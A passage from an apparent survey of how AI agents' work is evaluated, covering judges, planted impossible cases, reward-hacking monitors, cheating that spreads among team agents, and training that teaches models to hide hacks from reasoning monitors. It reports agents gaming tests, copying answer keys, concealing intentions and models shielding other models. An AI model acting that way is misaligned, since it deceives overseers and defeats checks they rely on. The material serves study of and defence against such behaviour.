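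An early prototype shows why the format matters. It was tuning a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and one change replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the judge's answers, so it recorded a 3 for everything. Most of the human ratings were near 3, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the change.

Wahi reports 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds of improvement:

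| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The change told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| The change replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder | 1 |
| An agent passed a case that no honest agent could pass | 1 |

The total overstates the support for the fixed checks. It includes the placeholder, which by Wahi's own account the automated system adopted and only a human audit caught. It also includes two drafts with too many examples, which occurred because the drafting model's instructions allowed three examples while the check allowed one. That leaves three clear catches. The six falls in the pass rate are better evidence, but they support running the tests again, since the fixed checks and the judge had both let those changes through. One of the changes cut a pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent.

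The fixed checks are still worth having because they use almost no computation. In one run on 100 cases, diagnosing, drafting and judging used about 15,000 tokens (the pieces of text providers count to measure a model's work), while running the tests used about 45 million. A check that prevents even one useless test run therefore saves more computation than it uses. Wahi did not run the system without the checks for comparison, and all the models came from one family.

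The design also splits the test cases into training and hidden cases at the start. The models that diagnose, draft and judge see only the training cases. After each round, the coordinator extracts a single pass rate for the hidden cases and raises a warning if the training score rises while the hidden score does not. Wahi uses the hidden score only as a warning, because a system that used it to select changes would gradually fit the hidden cases as well.

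The best evidence for this part comes from the run on 100 cases, with 81 for training and 19 hidden. The training score rose by 11.1 points (nine cases) and the hidden score by 10.5 (two cases), which Wahi takes as a sign that the improvement was general. Repeating an unchanged test often changes the result by one case, so a gain of two is encouraging but weak evidence. Most of the other hidden sets had between four and eight cases, and Wahi treats their scores as little more than a warning that something may be wrong.

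The third part of the design is to plant cases that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. The idea came from a mistake in one of the 47 contract cases, which required the agent to report a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a serious violation. No sensible reading of the contract gives that answer, so when agents passed the case, Wahi knew that they had seen the answer key. A planted case can reveal copying even if nobody knows how the agent got the answers.

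Wahi's evidence is a single accidental case, but Zhong and colleagues show that the method works on a larger scale, since all their impossible tasks are planted cases. One case is probably too few to catch occasional cheating. If an agent copies the answer in a tenth of cases and cannot tell which are planted, the chance of catching it with one planted case is 10 per cent. Raising that chance to 90 per cent takes 22 planted cases (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). Fewer may be enough if agents cheat more on cases they cannot solve. But an agent that recognised the planted cases could fail them on purpose.

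### May a machine write the criteria?

All these protections assume that somebody already has a good test, but many tasks, such as writing a useful report, have none. A fixed test can also hold back a system that improves itself. A researcher quoted in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) argues that such a test becomes "a ceiling the agent cannot climb past". *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), the research described there, lets agents and their evaluators develop together. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the evaluator stays fixed during each stage of the search, and that the system uses reliable answers it has held back to guide the evaluator's replacement.

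In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to build a metric from very few reliable answers. Their metric combines small detectors, each of which looks for one kind of defect. An evolutionary search creates, combines and discards detectors, and favours metrics that agree with a reference set of ten items. The search also uses the degree of consensus on outputs without known answers. An audit then compares the metric with further reference items that the search never reads.

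The audit is necessary because ten items are easy to match by luck. If each item needs a yes or a no, a metric that guesses at random has one chance in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of matching all ten. A search through 5,000 such metrics would find about five that match every item. If the audit used ten different items, each of those five would have one chance in 1,024 of passing.

Zhang and colleagues used the evolved metric to improve agents' skills, meaning their reusable instructions, on programming, database queries and report writing. They compared the improvement on held-out tasks with the improvement from the same process when it used true answers or, where there were none, the best available rubric:

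share retained = gain with the evolved metric / gain with the reference metric

The evolved metrics achieved between 88 and 110 per cent of the reference metric's improvement. If the reference metric raised a score from 50 to 60, 88 per cent would mean reaching 58.8. A share above 100 per cent could be due to chance or to an imperfect rubric, so it does not show that an evolved metric can outperform the ground truth.

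When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards that tied the metric to the reference items, the metric became a detector that found nothing useful. The pharmacy agent's criterion was similarly empty. In the report-writing task, the evolved skills came to exploit the rubric. An independent judge caught this, and adding or changing one detector fixed it. Another judge then preferred the new reports to the originals in 77 per cent of decided pairs. This figure excludes undecided pairs, so if 40 of every 100 pairs were undecided, the new reports would have won only about 46 of the 100.

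The result therefore supports machine-written criteria only where reliable references exist and the search cannot reach all of them. Zhang and colleagues depended on the reference items to keep the metric meaningful and on an outside judge to find the gaming. The items also have to be correct, and with only ten, a single mistake affects a tenth of the evidence. In one of Wahi's cases, a software error labelled a contract as compliant even though it lacked the required tax clauses. The agent had correctly reported the missing clauses, but the system treated the report as an error and deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

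Lin and colleagues tried to do without reference answers. In their system, the task's requirements stay fixed, but the evaluator can change how it checks them. For a budget spreadsheet, it might move from looking at column headings to reading the cells and recalculating the totals. A separate reviewer compares the old and new evaluators' reports on the same work, and the system adopts the new evaluator only if the reviewer prefers its report whichever of the two is shown first.

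| Pass rate | Business software tasks | Banking service tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% |
| Evaluator's procedure fixed | 35.4% | 47.1% |
| Evaluator's procedure can change | 37.0% | 49.5% |
| Search guided by the benchmark's own scores | 42.6% | 56.4% |

Lin and colleagues thus achieved about 70 per cent of the improvement obtained using the benchmark's own scores. The comparison is rough, because the search in the last row used a different method and was graded on the same scores it had learned from. Most of the improvement remained when the evaluator's procedure stayed fixed. Letting it change added 1.6 and 2.4 points, about as much as the results varied between repeated runs.

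## When does a separate evaluator still pass bad work?

Keeping the evaluator out of the executor's reach prevents tampering, but the evaluator can still be too lenient or measure the wrong thing. The evaluator in Anthropic's application-building harness ran separately from the executor and tried out the finished program, but in early runs it still approved work with serious faults.

### Faults found and then excused

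Anthropic's Rajasekaran describes Claude as a poor tester unless it is given special instructions. The evaluator would find a real fault, decide it was minor, and approve the work. It also tended to test only the obvious uses of a feature, so it missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran found that even a separate evaluator, which is not judging its own output, tends to be generous towards anything a language model has produced.

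Rajasekaran corrected this by reading the evaluator's logs, looking for verdicts that seemed wrong, and changing its instructions to address them. The grading became reasonable after several rounds. For web pages, where no test can settle whether a design is original, Rajasekaran also gave the evaluator examples with a detailed breakdown of each score. These brought its judgement closer to Rajasekaran's and reduced drift in the scores from round to round. Making the executor critical of its own work was much harder than making a separate evaluator sceptical.

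Even after tuning, the evaluator missed small layout problems, awkward controls and bugs in deeply nested features. It also could not hear, so it was little help in judging how the music-production program sounded.

Instructions that correct an evaluator's verdicts on particular logs may not improve its verdicts on new ones, so it is worth setting some logs aside and comparing its verdicts on them with a person's. Such instructions can also easily make the evaluator too strict. An evaluator that rejects everything never passes bad work, so the comparison has to include good work that it wrongly rejects.

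### When the evaluator costs more than it saves

An evaluator is worth using only if the executor makes enough mistakes for it to catch. With Claude Opus 4.5, the applications were close to the limit of what the executor could build alone, and the evaluator caught significant faults throughout. Claude Opus 4.6 could do more of the same work unaided, so the evaluator became unnecessary overhead on those tasks, though it still helped with the hardest parts of a build.

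Suppose an evaluation costs $10 and catches 60 per cent of serious faults, and catching one early saves $200. If the executor leaves a serious fault in a share p of its runs, the evaluator saves an average of 0.6 × $200 × p = $120p per run, so it pays for itself if p is above about 8 per cent. With a model that leaves a serious fault in 30 per cent of runs, it saves $36 for every $10 spent, but at 5 per cent it saves only $6. A developer can't know that the fault rate has fallen to 5 per cent without checking, so it makes sense to keep evaluating a random sample of runs even after dropping the evaluator from the rest.

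Rajasekaran argues that every part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date as models improve. The first attempt to simplify the harness removed many parts at once. The simpler version did not match the original's performance, and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered. Rajasekaran then removed one part at a time and checked the effect of each.

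### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

However carefully a developer tunes it, a model judge will make some mistakes, so the share of work it passes differs from the share that is good. If we know how often it makes each kind of mistake, we can correct for them. Let T be the true share of good work, s the rate at which the judge passes good work, and f the rate at which it passes bad work. Both good and bad work contribute to the passes:

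observed pass rate = sT + f(1 − T)

Solving for T gives

T = (observed pass rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a judge passes 72 per cent of an agent's work, including 95 per cent of the good work and 40 per cent of the bad. The share of work that is actually good is then (0.72 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or about 58 per cent. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

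To estimate s and f, people have to grade a sample of work that the judge has also graded. If the judge passed 40 of 100 bad pieces of work in that sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for f would run from about 0.30 to 0.50, and T could be from 49 to 65 per cent. The estimate of T is much less certain when s and f are close together. The strong reader in the signup experiment accepted five of the eight good changes and four of the ten bad ones, so s − f was only 0.225. An error of five percentage points in its observed pass rate would shift the estimate of T by 22 percentage points.

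The correction gives only an average. In the first example, 23 per cent of the work that passed is bad, and the user doesn't know which pieces. The rate f also depends on the agent. Advani's judges tended to believe confident closing messages, so a new agent that wrote more of them would probably have a higher f. A correction based on an older agent would then overstate the new agent's performance.

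A judge is more likely to let bad work through if the agent can try again. Suppose the judge passes 10 per cent of bad attempts. If the agent submits ten bad attempts and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

Retries do the most damage on tasks that the agent cannot do. Suppose a judge passes 95 per cent of good work and 10 per cent of bad work. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of being good, about 80 per cent of the accepted work is good, however many attempts the agent gets. If each attempt has only a 2 per cent chance, about 16 per cent of the accepted work is good. With one attempt per task, the judge would accept the agent's work on 12 per cent of these harder tasks. With up to ten attempts, the judge would accept something on 71 per cent of them, and most of that work would be bad.

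Real attempts are not independent. A judge that reliably notices a particular fault will reject it every time, which makes retries safer than calculated. But an agent that reads the judge's comments may learn how to satisfy the judge without fixing the fault. Limiting the number of attempts helps in both cases. Another option is to require a second judgement after the work passes. If the two judgements are independent, bad work has a 1 per cent chance of passing both on each attempt, or about a 10 per cent chance over ten attempts. However, good work passes both only 90 per cent of the time.

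A second judgement is worth much less if it comes from the same model, because the two will share many mistakes. Using that model as the executor too makes this worse. Suppose its first draft contains 100 faults, ten of which the model cannot recognise. The executor checks the draft and fixes 60 of the other 90. The model cannot recognise ten of the 40 faults that remain, so an evaluator that runs on it will miss at least a quarter of them, compared with a tenth of the original faults. This would happen even if the evaluator had no self-preference. A different model should catch some of these faults, although Dooskin found that different models make many of the same errors. Developers should estimate f from the executor's finished work, because an evaluator that does well on a general collection of faulty programs may do much worse on faults that have survived the executor's own check.

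### A correct count of the wrong thing

Measuring results directly avoids a judge's errors, but the measurement can still be too narrow. In Park and Choi's signup experiment, one of the agent's changes removed email verification. Simulated signups rose, so a rule that accepts any rise would approve the change. The strong reader rejected it over concerns about unverified signups, and the experiment counted the rejection as a mistake.

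On a real website, the reader might well have been right. Suppose a page with verification gets 100 signups, all with working email addresses. Without verification, it gets 120, but 25 of the addresses are mistyped or belong to automated programs, so the owner can reach only 95 people instead of 100. The simulator rewards removing any step, whatever that step does, so an agent could also gain by removing a page that explains the price.

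The owner could instead count the accounts still in use after a month, which is closer to what she wants but takes much longer. She could also add a second measure that must not get worse, such as the share of addresses that accept mail. A model that reads the changes could also help, because it may notice a harm that nobody thought to measure. In the experiment, giving the model a veto would also have blocked two rewrites that raised signups, so it would be better to have it refer doubtful changes to a person.

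The live web service that prompted Park and Choi's research used a broader rule. Its evaluator read the database, the code change history and the web analytics. Once results had been flat for too long, it accepted a round of work only if the agent had launched a real way of attracting users, made a product improvement that held up when checked against outside user profiles, or escalated a decision. An agent can't satisfy this rule by raising one number, but it could still launch something useless. The controlled experiment did not test the rule.

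### Too many alarms to check

An auditor can catch nearly all cheating and still be of little use if it also flags many honest agents. OpenTools' news report *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which GPT-5 caught about 98 per cent of reward hacking in agents' logs. The auditing also produced 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so only 40 per cent of the alerts were genuine. If reviewers had time to check only a fifth of the alerts, chosen at random, they would confirm about a fifth of the flagged cheating, and the rest would get through.

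The ratio of false alarms to catches depends on the *base rate*, the share of logs that contain cheating. An auditor that catches 98 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest logs will raise three false alarms for every two catches when the base rate is about 3.3 per cent. With the same catch rate, an auditor that wrongly flags only 1 per cent of honest logs will reach that ratio when the base rate is about 0.7 per cent. A developer can therefore infer little about the reviewers' workload from a catch rate of 98 per cent.

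METR (2025) reports on monitors tested on MALT, its dataset of agent runs. When the monitors wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest runs, the best of them caught around 80 to 90 per cent of the bad ones. The table assumes a monitor that catches 85 per cent, and applies it to the rates of gaming and severe overselling found in three of the studies described earlier:

| Setting | Base rate | Share of alerts that are genuine |
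|---|---|---|
| Open-ended research tasks (Huang and colleagues) | 30% | 88% |
| Coding sessions from SWE-chat | 2% | 26% |
| Transluce's own coding sessions | 0.1% | 2% |

The same monitor would be very useful for the research tasks but nearly useless for Transluce's sessions. METR similarly concludes that such monitors can help where people have time to review some false alarms, but need to improve a lot where people do not.

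A second, more careful check can reduce the reviewers' load. In 10,000 sessions, if 2 per cent involved cheating, the monitor would raise 170 genuine alerts and 490 false ones. If a second check kept 90 per cent of the genuine alerts and dismissed 80 per cent of the false ones, reviewers would receive 153 genuine alerts and 98 false ones. The share of alerts that were genuine would rise from 26 to 61 per cent, while the share of cheating caught would fall from 85 to 77 per cent. These figures assume that the second check does not share the first one's mistakes.

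Honest failures are a likely source of false alarms, because an agent that tried and failed may leave a log similar to that of an agent that cheated. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tests monitors on this distinction and counts false alarms on honest failures separately from those on honest successes. Each monitor judged runs from different amounts of evidence, such as the task and the agent's final report alone, or those two plus a full log of the agent's actions and their results. More capable monitors, as measured by having each model attempt the task itself, were better at telling hacking from failure. A Gemini model succeeded in nine out of ten attempts, one smaller model in two, and another in none. Perhaps a model that cannot do a task also has trouble recognising an honest attempt at it.

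### Agents that see one another's work

In a team, the evaluator's verdict on one agent can also influence the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80 per cent of which ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on programming problems from ImpossibleBench, where a correct program always fails one faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In most of the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. The system marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected otherwise.

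Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone, but 33 per cent of agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of the lone agents, 30 of 68 cheated when given this sentence, while 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated when Vaid removed it.

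Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Exposure may not explain the whole gap, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat is likely to lead its teammates to cheat too. Vaid controlled for this by planting cheats. With the same model, one planted cheat raised the rate from 44 to 96 per cent. The effect is still very large, but the rate among agents that had seen no cheat was much higher than 4 per cent.

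In one experiment, a separate agent reviewed each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, but this did not stop other agents from cheating. The cheats stayed in the shared record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one (34 per cent) also cheated. A good reviewer would presumably reject most of the new cheats too, but each one is another chance for the reviewer to make a mistake, and the team has wasted effort on useless code.

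Vaid offers two explanations for why cheating spreads. Other agents may take an accepted cheat as a sign that the rule does not really apply, and they often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. They also learn a method that works. Both effects seem to matter. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent responsible, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. When lone agents were shown a cheat as anonymous code, with no sign that anyone had accepted it, cheating still rose from four of 60 agents to 12 of 60.

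A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came early. When agents read a warning in the team chat before the system had marked the cheat as accepted, 20 per cent of them cheated. After acceptance, 82 per cent cheated despite the same warning. In another experiment, in which one of six teammates had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. A similar note in the shared record instead of the chat made almost no difference.

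These results support withholding the "accepted" mark until the code has passed hidden tests, as Vaid recommends. Removing rejected code from the shared record and keeping only the reason for the rejection would probably also help, but nobody has tested this. Starting with a new agent may help too. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on their next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

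Vaid also placed 256 agents in networks where each saw the code of six neighbours. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the others 2 per cent. But none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the problem. It also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results do not show how often cheating spreads in real teams.

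*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found a similar effect when a planted agent cheated and told its teammates. Other agents described cheating as "the team norm". The study found no clear evidence that the cheating then spread among the remaining agents. Among DeepSeek agents in teams where another agent had posted about cheating, 65 per cent of those that read the post cheated, compared with 60 per cent of those that did not read it. But few agents posted anything, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. In one exploratory run, an honest teammate did not reduce cheating, which is less encouraging than Vaid's results with warnings.

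### Every part approved, but nobody checks the whole

A team can also produce bad work without cheating. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where safety conflicts with cost. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. The test set had 28 cases among 100 patients, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, the average comes to $1,445.

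In each team, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only one to five points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. More capable models don't reliably work more safely in teams, and a good result on one task doesn't predict the result on another.

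Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams did not consistently get back to the single agent's level when a reviewer had to approve every part before the coder could finish it. This was true whether the reviewers were separate agents, the other coders or the manager, and even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

The likely reason is *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the whole program on real data, so they found fewer harmful results, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. On the sepsis task, the single agent's average safety score was 24 points higher than the teams' across all five models. Srinivasan and colleagues estimated the difference at four points after adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to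 fix it. These three behaviours account for 84 per cent of the gap (0.202 / 0.241). On the news task, the link between these behaviours and safety was weaker and was consistent only for Opus 4.7.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. The lead made teams more likely to test the whole program and fix the problems they found, while the document seems to have made the coders more cautious about their own parts. Together, these changes brought teams to about the single agent's level on the sepsis task and close to it on the news task, except with Opus 4.6. The lead's authority to act is probably important, since a reviewer who sees only one part can approve it correctly and still miss a fault in how the parts work together.

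The study covers only Claude models. A language model identified the three behaviours from the transcripts, and it was given each run's outcome, which may have influenced the results. The safety scores also use the single agent's choice as the standard. Because the two goals conflict, a program that catches fewer sepsis cases also costs less, so a team's result is worse only if safety should come first. Putting safety first seems reasonable for a fatal disease.

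There is also some evidence that models may protect other models from harmful consequences, so an evaluator could be more lenient if its verdict affects what happens to the executor.

### Training the executor to satisfy the evaluator

A developer with a good monitor may want to use it in training, penalising the executor whenever the monitor catches it cheating. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that this can favour cheating that the monitor misses. The argument assumes only a reward for completing the task, a penalty for detected violations, and an imperfect monitor.

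Suppose an agent gains one point for completing a task and loses two if the monitor catches it cheating. It completes the task 30 per cent of the time when it works honestly and 80 per cent of the time when it cheats. If the monitor catches a share d of cheats, cheating earns 0.8 − 2d on average and honest work earns 0.3, so cheating earns more whenever d is below 25 per cent. A monitor that catches 40 per cent of cheats overall may still catch only 20 per cent of one particular kind. That kind earns 0.4 on average, so training will favour it over honest work. As the agent shifts towards this kind of cheating, the monitor's overall catch rate falls towards 20 per cent.

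A larger penalty lowers the break-even point but does not remove it. Baum also warns that separate training in good behaviour may not be enough, because a model that can distinguish it from ordinary tasks may learn to follow the rules only during that training. Further training can then make an agent less safe by making it better at evading the monitor.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives results, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), from a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run penalised shortcuts, and the penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model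 did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46, while those the model discussed fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that searched the reasoning for hacking terms would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

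In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model discussed hacking roughly the same amount throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model discuss hacking less. It does not establish that the penalty also caused the increase in hacking, which might have happened without it.

Agents may learn to hide their intentions even when their reasoning isn't penalized. Vaid cites two earlier experiments. In one, agents trained against a monitor of their reasoning kept cheating but hid their intentions. In the other, similar concealment arose when the penalty applied only to the model's final output, and it carried over to new tasks.

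A developer can instead use the monitor's alerts to find and fix the flaw that made cheating possible. For example, if a coding agent passes by editing a test file, the developer can make the file read-only. This removes the reward for editing the file without rewarding concealment. If the developer must penalize the agent, a second monitor is worth keeping, one that is not used in training and checks different evidence. If the two monitors' results start to differ, the agent may be learning to pass the first monitor's checks without becoming more honest.
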